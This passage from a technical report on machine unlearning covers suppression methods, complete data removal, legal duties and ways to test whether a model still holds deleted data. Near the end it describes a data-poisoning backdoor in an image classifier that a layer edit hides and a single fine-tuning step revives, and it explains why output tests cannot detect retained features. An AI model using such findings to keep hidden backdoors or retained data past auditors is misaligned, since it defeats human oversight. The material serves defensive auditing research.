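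Preparing the stored directions took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU. The text encoder has 22 million parameters, about 0.3% the size of the largest model tested, so it adds little computation to each query.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use no gate in *Representation Unlearning*. They train a small transformation that an image classifier applies to every picture just before its final layer. The training keeps the representations of retained pictures in place and moves those of forgotten pictures towards the average for all pictures. This worked well for whole classes. When they deleted ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 0.6% on those classes and within a point of the retrained model's on the others.

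The transformation was much less effective on individual records. When Almudévar and Ortega used it to suppress a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the success rate of a membership attack fell only from 58.0% to 57.7%, compared with 54.2% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100 the rate did not fall. A class has its own region among the representations, but a single photograph of a dog presumably lies among many retained dogs, so it is hard to move without moving them. The transformation takes about a microsecond per picture. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the representation before the transformation still encodes the forget set, so the method protects only against people who use the model through an interface.

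### ERASE: changing the input when it seems to belong to the target

ERASE, a method for classifiers from September 2026, changes the input. Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, apply it to models that predict a broad class, such as insects, when the operator wants to forget one subclass, such as cockroaches:

1. For every training picture, the program works out whether making each pixel value slightly larger would raise or lower the loss. It averages these signs over each subclass and stores the result, an array the size of one picture.
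2. When a request arrives, it combines the cockroach direction, $\delta_f$, with the average direction of the other insects, $\delta_r$, into a single change $\epsilon_f\delta_f-\epsilon_r\delta_r$. It fits the two strengths on training pictures of insects, so that the change causes errors on cockroaches and as few as possible on other insects.
3. The model first classifies each new picture as usual. If the prediction is "insect", the program adds the stored change, scaled to the picture, and the model classifies it again. All other predictions stand.

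The trigger is coarse, so the change applies to every picture the model first classifies as an insect, including beetles and mantises that should stay recognizable. It isn't applied to a cockroach that the model first classifies as a reptile. The table shows average accuracy (%) over many choices of subclass.

| Data | Forgotten subclass, before | Forgotten subclass, after | Rest of its broad class, before | Rest of its broad class, after |
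|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (vision transformer) | 90.0 | 27.9 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.5 | 14.6 | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| Brain recordings (seizure or not) | 97.1 | 71.1 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Human activity | 97 | 76 | 96 | 93 |

Accuracy across all retained Tiny ImageNet classes fell by less than a percentage point. One competing method that changes the weights reduced accuracy on the forgotten subclass to almost zero, but also cut accuracy across the retained classes to 34%. ERASE was much less effective on the brain and activity data.

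Chakrabarti and Baranwal report no comparison with a retrained model, and ERASE probably would not match one. A model that has learned "insect" from beetles and mantises would probably still recognize many cockroaches as insects. Lowering accuracy to 14.6% may suit an operator who wants to block a category, but it goes further than retraining without the cockroach pictures would.

The model classifies an input a second time only when the trigger fires. If this happens for one input in 40, the average computation rises by 2.5%. But the extra time could reveal to an observer that a picture triggered the defence. Always running the model twice would hide this but double the computation. The researchers also warn that the stored directions are sensitive, and they leave repeated and simultaneous requests to future work.

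### Whether half strength means half the data

An operator may want to weaken a source's influence instead of suppressing it entirely, as GRAM's adjustable modules allow. Halving a module's output does not necessarily give the same result as training with the source at half weight. In the toy model from the start, the average of 2, 4 and 12, a module holding the influence of the 12 would add 3 to a base of 3. Halving that module's output gives 4.5, while training with the 12 at half weight gives 4.8.

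In this model, with $n$ retained records and one record at weight $w$, the share of that record's full influence that remains is

$$\frac{w\,(n+1)}{n+w}$$

At half weight, this is 60% for $n=2$ and almost exactly 50% for $n=1000$, so halving the output is a good approximation when a record is one of many. When $n=0$, half weight keeps 100%, because the model has nothing else to learn from. A whistleblower's name that appears in only one article is close to this case. With enough training, a model could learn the name completely even at half weight, but halving a module's output might make the model unsure of it.

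Converting scores to probabilities adds another difference. Suppose a module raises a name's score relative to the alternatives from −2 to 2, which raises its probability from 12% to 88%. At half output, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%, but a model trained with the data at half weight could give a different probability. GRAM's smooth rise in performance therefore shows that the control works, but showing that it is equivalent to reweighting the data would require a comparison with a model trained that way.

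Merchant and Levy varied the strength of forgetting, $\alpha$, and found that the best match to retraining on both text benchmarks was near 1.5. If $\alpha$ were the fraction of influence removed, the best match should be at 1. Lower values left too much of the forget set's influence, and higher ones suppressed too much. In the whistleblower example, the name's probability is 52% at $\alpha=0.5$, 23% at 1 and 7% at 1.5.

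They also tried the method on an image generator, with half the dog breeds as the forget set. They used another model to check whether each picture showed the requested breed.

| $\alpha$ | Forgotten breeds shown (%) | Retained breeds shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 96 |
| 1 | 20 | 96 |
| 2 | 20 | 97 |
| 5 | 1 | 96 |
| 10 | 1 | 96 |

Most of the effect came as the strength rose from 0 to 1, and raising it from 1 to 2 changed nothing. An operator who wants a particular degree of forgetting therefore has to calibrate the setting. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* did this by trying values from 0.5 to 1.5 and choosing the one that brought the model closest to a retrained one. Developers of large models usually don't have a retrained model to compare against.

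An analyst who tests an investment strategy on past data and wants the model to ignore the 2008 financial crisis needs precise suppression. If people at the time saw a 20% chance of a recession, a model with too much suppression would give a lower figure. In principle, it would make more sense to give a source half weight by training $q$ with that source at half weight than by halving $\alpha$, because $q$ would then represent the model the operator wants.

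### When suppression is enough

Suppression doesn't require the model to have been trained in a special way. An operator can often apply it on the day a request arrives and undo it if the request turns out to be mistaken. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose using their method as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model. For example, a developer could suppress a newspaper article today and leave it out of the next scheduled training run.

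Suppression at inference also allows different rules for different users. Takashiro and colleagues describe a company assistant that should discuss confidential projects with employees but not with outside consultants. Removing the information from the model would take it away from both groups, unless the company ran two models. With suppression, the operator uses a login system to identify the user and then applies the matching rule. If the confidential material sits in a separate module, leaving that module inactive is probably safer than telling the model in the prompt to withhold the material, because information held only in that module can't affect the answer.

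These methods don't protect against someone who holds the weights. Turani and colleagues state that deleting GUARD-IT's stored directions restores the original model, and they recommend the method only where the operator keeps the weights private. Suppression is not enough if a developer plans to publish the weights or is mainly concerned about theft. It also does little for a patient who objects to a hospital keeping any trace of their data, especially since most of these methods store new information derived from the forget set.

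When the weights are private, the decision to use a gate depends on how much harm a missed trigger would do. A gate that misses 14% of direct questions may be acceptable for reducing how often a model recites song lyrics. It would be dangerous as the only protection for the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, because a single correct answer is enough to reveal where they live.

The number of queries matters too, because suppression adds computation to each one. Merchant and Levy found that they could instead train the large model to imitate its own corrected outputs, after which it no longer needs the small models. This training takes a lot of computation at the start, so it is worthwhile only for heavily used models. For a single historical test of an investment strategy, suppression takes less computation, and the analyst can use the full model again afterwards.

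## What a complete removal would have to cover

An operator who wants to remove the withdrawn newspaper article, not just suppress it, first has to decide whether anything beyond the file in the training set counts as part of the article. Other websites may have copied or paraphrased it, some of its facts can be inferred from other reporting, and the developer may have used the model trained on it to build other models and datasets. Removing the file's influence exactly can still leave all of these untouched.

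### The file, its copies and its facts

The exact methods described so far can delete the file if it is a separate record or source. Copies are harder to remove because similarity alone doesn't determine which texts belong in the forget set. A search for exact duplicates would miss a news site's article that retold the story in its own words. A search for similar meaning would find that article, but it would also find one that a rival newspaper based on its own interview with the same whistleblower, which should stay. To tell the two apart, the developer has to know which article was derived from the file.

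Some facts survive even without copies, because a model can work them out. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a memorization score that measures how much a model's answer depends on one record. For a record with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the score is

$$P_{\text{with}}\left[f(x)=y\right]-P_{\text{without}}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

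The first term is the chance that a model $f$ trained on all the data answers correctly, and the second is the same chance for a model trained without the record. Suppose a model states the regulator's fine correctly 90% of the time, and would do so 88% of the time without the article, so the score is 0.02. The two figures for the whistleblower's name might be 80% and 0%, which gives a score of 0.8. A complete deletion lowers the first figure to the second in each case, but not below it.

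*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning*, a controlled study from 2026, proves that if the developer deletes records at random, a model retrained without them should on average do as well on them as on any new data. Judging deletion by how badly the model does on the forget set would therefore be a mistake.

A complete removal would also have to cover skills the model learned from the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a developer who trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The other company demands that the developer remove their influence from the model. Afterwards, the model may refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. If a model retrained without them would lack this extra ability, a complete removal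 has to take it away, however useful it is. One newspaper article is unlikely to teach a measurable skill, but a publisher's whole archive might.

### What the developer built from the model

The article's influence can also spread into other files, many of which the developer made after training.

| Where the influence may survive | How it got there | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, logs and stored sums | The developer saved them during training, sometimes to make deletion possible | Correct or erase each one |
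| Fine-tuned versions | They started from weights that had learned the article | Delete the source in every version, or fine-tune the cleaned model again |
| Synthetic data | The model used the article's details when it wrote training text | Find the affected text, or generate all of it again |
| Distilled models | A smaller model learned from the original model's answers | Train the smaller model again on the cleaned model's answers |
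| Caches | The operator stored answers for reuse | Clear them |
| Backups | They contain older copies of any of the above | Erase them, or repeat the deletion after restoring one |

Distilled models are probably the hardest case, because the article was never in their training data. Suppose the original model wrote a million practice questions for a smaller one, and 40 of them mention the whistleblower. The developer can delete those 40 and retrain the smaller model, but all million came from a model that had trained on the article, so a complete removal requires generating them all again. Built-in forgetting in the original model makes this easier, because the developer can switch off the article's influence before regenerating the questions. It doesn't change the smaller model's weights, so the developer still has to retrain that model unless it has removable parts too. If the developer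 has published the weights, they can't change other people's copies and fine-tuned versions.

Backups complicate erasure even in ordinary databases. In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, published *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, for which 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The report accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, since its purpose is to survive an attack intact, but says the organisation should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores. For a model, that would mean keeping a list of deleted sources and repeating every deletion on an old checkpoint before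 using it.

### One person in 500 articles

People ask for deletion by naming a person or a work, but most built-in designs delete sources that the developer defined before training. A design with one source per article would fit the newspaper's request but not one from the whistleblower, because she wants her name removed wherever it appears.

Suppose a hospital doctor appears in 500 local news articles. Five are profiles of her, 45 contain a paragraph or more about her, and 450 mention her in passing, for example in a report on a new car park. She asks the developer to remove her personal data.

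NULLs uses 100 sinks per article from a pool of 8,000. Permanently zeroing the sinks of all 500 articles would leave about 0.2% of the pool working, while zeroing only those of the 50 articles with much about her would leave 53%. Even if the operator only switches the sinks off, the model loses its information about the car park, and the shared backbone may still contain her profession.

SISA does no better. With 20 shards, each one almost certainly contains some of the 500 articles, so the developer has to retrain everything. FlexOlmo could remove the influence of a whole publisher's data, but that is far too much if the publisher has not withdrawn, and it would leave other articles about her in place if several publishers wrote about her.

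An external fact memory fits the request best. The operator can look up every entry with the doctor as its subject, such as her employer or date of birth. But this search would miss the entries that have her as the value, such as (Riverside Clinic, director) → her name. The model may also have learned sentences about her that the annotation never turned into entries.

The choice of method depends on what she is entitled to. Dropping all 500 articles and editing her out of them lead to different retrained models:

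$$\text{Train}(D\setminus U)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{Train}\left((D\setminus U)\cup U'\right)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $U$ is the 500 articles, and $U'$ is the same articles without her details. Deleting sources is meant to produce the first model, but the second is much closer to what she asked for and keeps the information about the car park.

A developer could try to plan for such requests by treating each person as a source. But a sentence like "Dr Hart accused Councillor Meyer of lying" concerns two people, and removing it for one also removes it for the other. Finding the mentions is also difficult. Some articles will call her only "the surgeon", and others will be about someone with the same name. If the search finds 98% of the right articles, ten remain, and one is enough to reveal a home address. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues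 (2024), raises the same problem for photographs. A request to delete someone's pictures might or might not include family photos and shots with the person in the background.

Post-hoc methods let the developer target the person directly, but Krishnan and colleagues found that facts repeated often in the training data are harder to remove. They also trained small models to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain people, but the models could still complete at least 98% of those people's biographies. Post-hoc unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found that it does the most harm to knowledge close to the forget set and less harm to more distant subjects, so the model's knowledge of the doctor's colleagues and hospital would be most at risk.

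The scope of a request to remove a creative work is also hard to define. A novelist can identify the text of a novel, but reviews quote it, fans summarize it, and a film may retell the story. US copyright protects the author's expression but not the facts or ideas in a book, so a summary may be lawful even if it lets the model answer every question about the plot.

### Why removed data can reappear in the outputs

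Bogen and colleagues argue that even if the developer solves all these problems and retrains from scratch without any text about the doctor, there is no guarantee about what the model will produce. Models generalize, so they can generate things that were not in their training data.

A model can produce content that resembles data missing from its training set. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's holiday photographs from Disney World, and the model produced a recognizable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name. A language model could likewise produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

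A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt. If many patients with a certain age, address and occupation have the same illness, a user could type in those details for someone whose record has been deleted, and a model trained on the other patients' records might correctly guess that person's illness. No deletion method can prevent this, because the information comes from other people's data and from the prompt.

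Widening the forget set helps only up to a point. A developer could remove every picture of comic books, spiders, and red and blue costumes to stop an image generator from drawing Spider-Man, but the model would also lose a lot of knowledge that nobody objected to. Filtering the outputs is more direct, but the filter has to recognize Spider-Man, so the system still contains information about him even if the model no longer does.

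This is a strong argument against promising that deletion will stop a model from revealing the information, but a weaker one against deletion itself. Bogen and colleagues accept that if someone objects to a company using their data without consent, removing the data may be enough. Inferences from other people's properly obtained data may then be acceptable. Someone who fears exposure needs control over the model's outputs, whether or not the data is deleted.

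### Whether retraining gives a single answer

The retrained model has served as the standard throughout, but retraining can give different results depending on the order of the records, so the standard isn't fully defined until that order is specified. The earlier toy model was a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new record. Without the 12, its records are 2 and 4. Training on 2 and then 4 gives 2.5, while training on 4 and then 2 gives 2.

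Developers train language models in a deliberate order, for example on general text first, then instructions, then refusals of dangerous requests. The result mentioned at the start, from *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, applies to methods that are used after training and rely only on gradients computed on the data to be forgotten, without information about this order.

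The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Each stage fits its own data while staying close to the previous stage's weights, so two models that see the same stages in opposite orders end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set then magnifies the difference. With one weight, one forgotten record with input $x$, and step size $\eta$, the gap after $t$ steps is

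$$\Delta_t=(1+2\eta x^2)^t\,\Delta_0$$

If $x=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the gap grows by 10% per step. A gap of 0.1 becomes 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.7 after 50. Two models this far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model.

The proof assumes that both models should match a single retrained model. One could object that each should instead match a model retrained in its own order. The standard would then hold, but the method would still fail because it has no access to the order and so cannot determine which retrained model to match.

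This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on language models. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets: instructions, the invented TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusals. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. Retraining without the refusals would therefore use the same three datasets in the same order for all four versions, so they shared one target.

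The researchers then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, and the versions diverged within a few steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Forgetting was slowest for the most recently learned data in all but one combination of model and method. In the larger models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

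Training order also affected whether removing one wording of an answer made another wording less likely. In a smaller test, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, and the researchers removed one of them. Only the removed wording became less likely after four of the six training orders, while both did after the other two.

The theorem does not cover three kinds of method: those that use the retain set, those that change training to prepare for deletion, and certified methods with stronger assumptions or more access. Built-in forgetting belongs to the second kind, but any design outside the theorem still needs evidence that it matches the retrained model.

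Preparing for deletion also has a drawback, which *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) analyzes for developers who keep only the model and discard everything else. Suppose a simple classifier stores the smallest positive example as its threshold. A dataset with positive examples at 3 and 5 gives a threshold of 3, and so does one with positive examples at 3 and 9. If someone deletes the 3, the threshold should become 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the deletion program receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't get both right.

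To handle such requests, the model has to store more information than it needs for prediction. For $n$ records drawn from $N$ possible values, the ordinary classifier stores about $\log(N/n)$ bits about its data. Supporting deletion of up to $m$ records requires on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits. If $N/n=1000$, prediction needs about 10 bits and, ignoring constant factors, 100 deletions need about 1,000. For support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, the researchers proved that no useful method limited to the model and the forget set can give a fixed guarantee for every dataset.

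A developer can keep the information needed for removal outside the model, as retained data, checkpoints or logs. Wherever it is kept, someone has to store more about the training data so that people can later have it deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to keep as little personal data as possible.

The order of deletions can also matter. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable* (2026) holds the trained model fixed and studies how the result depends on the order in which a developer processes a batch of pending requests. The order makes no difference when deletion is exact and there is no randomness to exploit, as in ridge regression with stored sums.

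### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

So far, this report has used "deletion" to mean removing the influence of particular data. Many papers use "machine unlearning" for something broader, such as making a model forget how to build a weapon. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed opposite ways to end the confusion.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. They would call the other goals suppression, editing or alignment, mainly because what those goals require depends on someone's policy. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or the films. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital. Specifying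 a dataset avoids this ambiguity, even if choosing the dataset was difficult.

They also argue that the loose usage has distorted the evidence. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, does not correspond to any set of deleted training data, so a low score shows that a capability is weaker but does not show whether the model matches one retrained without that data. TOFU does come with a retrained model, but some later studies left that model out and counted a failure to reproduce the answers as success, so a model that refused every question would do very well.

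Triantafillou and colleagues make almost the same distinction, but they use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour and "untraining" for removing particular data. They reason that training fits a finite set of examples while learning means generalizing beyond them, so unlearning should generalize too. A developer would supply some examples of a behaviour, and the method would remove all of it. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples of the behaviour and the developer has found only the subset $S$, unlearning aims for $\text{Train}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, while untraining aims for $\text{Train}(D\setminus S)$.

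The paper's example is a model that recognizes shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the circles, because many others remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. After unlearning, it recognizes neither shape. If the forget set already contains every circle and star, untraining and unlearning have the same goal.

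The groups agree that using one label for both problems leads researchers to use the wrong tests. The broader definition is weakest in its reliance on $S^{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that developers may be unable to list every instance of a behaviour, and that a few examples don't uniquely determine which behaviour they represent. For example, two circles and a star could stand for "circles and stars" or for "shapes in the left half of the page". The main weakness of the narrower definition is that it gives no name to what many safety researchers are trying to do. Yoon and colleagues say they could accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers if each qualifier has its own standard of success.

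### What European and US law require

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a limited right to erasure. According to the EDPB's erasure report, a person needs one of six grounds, which include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that the organisation no longer needs. Five exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. A newspaper might therefore be entitled to keep an article about the doctor, though the report criticizes some publishers for citing freedom of expression without documenting how they weighed it against the person's rights.

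How Article 17 applies to a trained model is less settled, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Requiring an entire model to be deleted because one of the millions of people in its training data objects would be an extreme reading. The closest thing to official guidance is the EDPB's opinion on AI models (2024). According to the opinion, a model is not automatically anonymous because it contains only weights, since information about people can remain "absorbed" in them. Before treating a model as anonymous, a regulator should have sufficient evidence that nobody using reasonable means can extract personal data about the people in the training set, and that the outputs do not relate to those people. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

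This standard differs from retraining, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. If a blog in the retain set still names the whistleblower, deleting the article can be exact without making the model anonymous. Conversely, a model from which nothing has been deleted might carry a faint influence from her data that nobody could extract. It could then count as anonymous, and data protection law would not apply to the model itself.

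The opinion also lists optional safeguards that can help a developer justify training on personal data without consent. A developer might give people time to object between collecting their data and using it, or grant erasure even where Article 17 doesn't require it. People could report personal data that a model repeats, along with the prompt that produced it, so that the developer can try a suitable unlearning technique. For models already in use, the list includes output filters and training that attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data, so it allows for both removal and suppression. The opinion calls the GDPR's requirement of data protection by design an essential safeguard but does not analyse it. That requirement seems the most natural legal basis for expecting built-in forgetting.

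Regulators have stronger powers if a developer trained a model unlawfully. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, mentions fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. Odia Kagan, of the law firm Fox Rothschild, adds that a regulator may order the developer to delete the model itself, after considering whether this would be proportionate and whether retraining is possible. A developer who could show that a smaller deletion was complete would presumably have a better case against losing the whole model.

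More recent European guidance focuses on keeping personal data out of training sets. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), opened for public consultation in July, recommends setting precise collection criteria, excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping, and filtering or anonymizing the data after collection.

In the United States, the duties vary by state and by field of law. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. California also treats inferences about a consumer as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Bogen and colleagues note that existing deletion rules tend to cover a defined set of data, such as the data linked to a user's account, whereas training sets rarely record whom each text is about. Regulators can also seek the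 destruction of a model that a company built on improperly collected data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

Under copyright law, an output infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression, and even then it may be lawful as fair use, for example in a parody. No deletion or filtering method can reliably make that judgment, which even courts find difficult. If a model retrained without an author's book still produces a similar passage, the passage may have come from quotations elsewhere in the data, so retraining does not settle whether it was copied.

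### What providers do with deletion requests

Large AI providers have said little publicly about what happens to a trained model after someone asks for deletion, and none appears to have announced a deployed model with built-in forgetting. In one of the few explicit statements, Anthropic said it has not used GRAM in any production model. Bogen and colleagues found that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress outputs. A plausible guess is that providers delete the original file, leave it out of future training and filter answers in the meantime, which would leave the current weights unchanged.

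Regulators have begun to look more closely at training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU privacy regulator for several global technology companies. In September, its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviewed five years of its AI supervision. It has separate sections on legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure. On 4 December, the DPC said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with a number of these companies in recent weeks about AI agents and related model training.

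## Testing whether a model still holds the data

A developer who has no proof that a deletion worked needs other evidence. A tester with a full copy of the model can run any input through it, read every hidden layer and train it further. Even with this access, showing that a deletion failed is much easier than showing that it succeeded.

### Tests of the outputs

Most studies look only at the model's outputs, measuring accuracy on the forget set or the success of a membership inference attack. A tester who has a retrained model can also run the same inputs through both models and measure how much their output probabilities differ.

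Low accuracy or a low attack score is easy to misread. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven post-hoc methods of removing one class from an image classifier. Six of them reduced accuracy on that class to zero or almost zero, as retraining did. A membership attack scored 81% on the original model, 26% on a retrained one, and 4% after they used Graves and colleagues' method of subtracting logged updates. A score far below the retrained model's is a mismatch, just as one far above it is, although papers usually count a lower score as better forgetting.

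Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, proved that records put through unlearning sit in different places among a model's internal features from records it never saw. An attack designed to separate training records from unseen ones can therefore miss the unlearned records even if the model has not forgotten them. Sun and colleagues instead estimate what share of the forget set now looks like unseen data, with an uncertainty range.

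Comparing the model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the data is better, but the result depends on which outputs the tester compares. Cho and colleagues found that a forgetting method can score better on a fixed set of reference answers while the model's full range of answers moves further from the retrained model's.

### Why matching outputs are not enough

In December 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no score computed from outputs can establish that a network has lost the data internally. Their proof constructs a counterexample. Let $f$ be the original model and $g$ any other model, such as a retrained one. The last step of $g$ multiplies its hidden features $h_g(x)$ by weights $V$ and adds a constant $b$. The new model $\tilde g$ computes the hidden features of both models, but gives those of the original a weight of zero:

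$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{bmatrix}V & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix}+b=V\,h_g(x)+b=g(x)$$

Suppose for some picture the retrained model has a single feature with the value 2, a weight of 3 and a constant of 1, so its output is 7. The original model's feature for that picture is 5. The combined model outputs 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 1, which is also 7. The two models' outputs match for every possible input, so accuracy, membership attacks and distance from the retrained model all give the same results as for $g$. But the hidden layer still contains the old features, and anyone who reads it can use them.

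A developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but a simpler edit has a similar effect. If the developer deletes the output unit for a class, the model cannot predict that class, so its accuracy on the forget set is zero. Accuracy on the other classes cannot fall, and the hidden layers are unchanged.

Despite the proof, output tests can still show that a deletion has failed. If a model recites the withdrawn newspaper article and a retrained model would not, the deletion has failed, whatever the model's hidden layers contain. The proof also assumes that the network could contain an extra branch. If the tester knows that a model is a ridge classifier on $d$ known features, its outputs on $d$ suitably chosen inputs determine all its weights, so no part of the model is hidden from the tester. Finally, the proof covers only tests of outputs, so a developer can still prove deletion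 from the way the weights were computed, as with written networks.

Relearning tests are not covered either, because they change the weights. During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight in the last layer is the output error multiplied by the feature. In the example, the hidden feature is 5, so its weight moves away from zero at the first step with an output error. The old features can then help the model relearn.

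### Comparing hidden layers with retrained models

Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the activations of one hidden layer. For example, they might train a probe to recognize the forgotten class. Such a probe scores above chance even on a model retrained without that class, so a good deletion doesn't have to lower the score to chance or zero.

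Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 without any pictures of cats. They kept the hidden layers fixed and fitted a new last layer to each network on all ten classes, cats included. These networks then recognized 65% to 67% of new cat pictures, compared with 85% for the original network. Features that a network learns from dogs and other animals evidently help it recognize cats too. A deletion that brought this score to zero would have removed more than the influence of the cat pictures.

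They therefore measure the distance from a band of retrained models:

$$\text{ProbeGap}_\ell(f)=\left|R_\ell(f)-\bar R_\ell\right|$$

Here $R_\ell(f)$ is the probe's score on model $f$ at layer $\ell$, and $\bar R_\ell$ is the average score of the retrained models at the same layer. In the cat test this average was 65.8%. Fine-tuning the original network on the retain set gave 83.3%, which is 17.5 points above the average, so the network still contained much of its information about cats. An edit that removed the directions most typical of cats gave 0%, which is 65.8 points below the average.

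In another test, researchers used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3. With almost all of them, the network's accuracy on 3s fell close to zero, so the researchers could not use accuracy to rank the methods. The table shows how often each resulting network recognized a 3 at its output, after the researchers refitted its last layer, and after they fitted a linear map from its hidden features to those of the original network.

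| Model | At the output (%) | Last layer refitted (%) | Features mapped back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Retrained (range of five) | 0 | 94–96 | 47–71 |
| Output unit deleted | 0 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Fine-tuned on retain set | 0 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Directions removed | 0 | 88.1 | 16.2 |

None of the approximate methods landed inside the retrained range on every probe.

A small gap is reassuring only for the probes and layers tested. After one edit to the digit network, a probe at the edited layer explained about 1% of the difference between forgotten and retained pictures, but a probe one layer later explained 46%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for every layer.

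Yong and colleagues compared whole layers. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, is higher when two models arrange the same pictures more similarly relative to each other, with a maximum of 1. Pairs of models retrained without the forgotten class scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on its pictures. All seven post-hoc methods scored lower, at most 0.63. The researchers checked six measures of this kind on an extra retrained model, which looked normal on five; the sixth was inconclusive. They take a result outside the retrained models' range to show that a model differs from a retrained one, but they don't treat a result inside the range as proof of forgetting.

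Being outside the range doesn't prove that the data are still there either. Subtracting logged updates gave a score of 0.09, far below the 0.58 of the untouched original, so this method had probably wrecked the features for the class instead of preserving them. A relearning test on five pictures of the forgotten class supports this reading:

| Model | Runs that relearned the class | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then (%) |
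|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Logged updates subtracted | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set. Its model shows the clearest sign of retained information, because it relearned early and still worked. SCRUB alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. Its model relearned fastest but could no longer recognize any other class, so its speed alone is weak evidence of retained information.

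A tester can also give a language model hints in the prompt. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that supply a summary of a forgotten book, or fine-tune the model on a small part of it, and reports that models often recover much of the rest.

### A backdoor that came back

A model can get a good output score and still contain a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered records to the training data, so that a particular mark in a picture makes the model give a label the attacker chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered 1% of a classifier's training pictures and assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of them. After retraining without that tenth, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of mark, because the other altered pictures were still in the training data. The retrained model is therefore the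 wrong target when the defender wants to remove a behaviour but has only some of the data that caused it.

Editing a single layer looked far more successful. The attack then worked only 1.5% to 7.8% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 0.2 points. But the layers before the edit still detected the mark. When the researchers edited the last layer, one training step on a batch with eight altered pictures raised the attack's success rate to between 76% and 100%. On a clean model, the rate after the same step was 1% to 2%. The rate for a new mark of the same type also stayed low after one step, so the edited model was recovering the old backdoor and not just learning quickly.

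After edits to a middle layer, the backdoor attack returned within one to ten training steps. The slower returns are weaker evidence that the model still held the backdoor, because clean models had also started to learn it by the tenth step, with success rates from 20% to 98%. A relearning test therefore needs a clean model trained for the same number of steps as a comparison.

### Auditing the deletion algorithm

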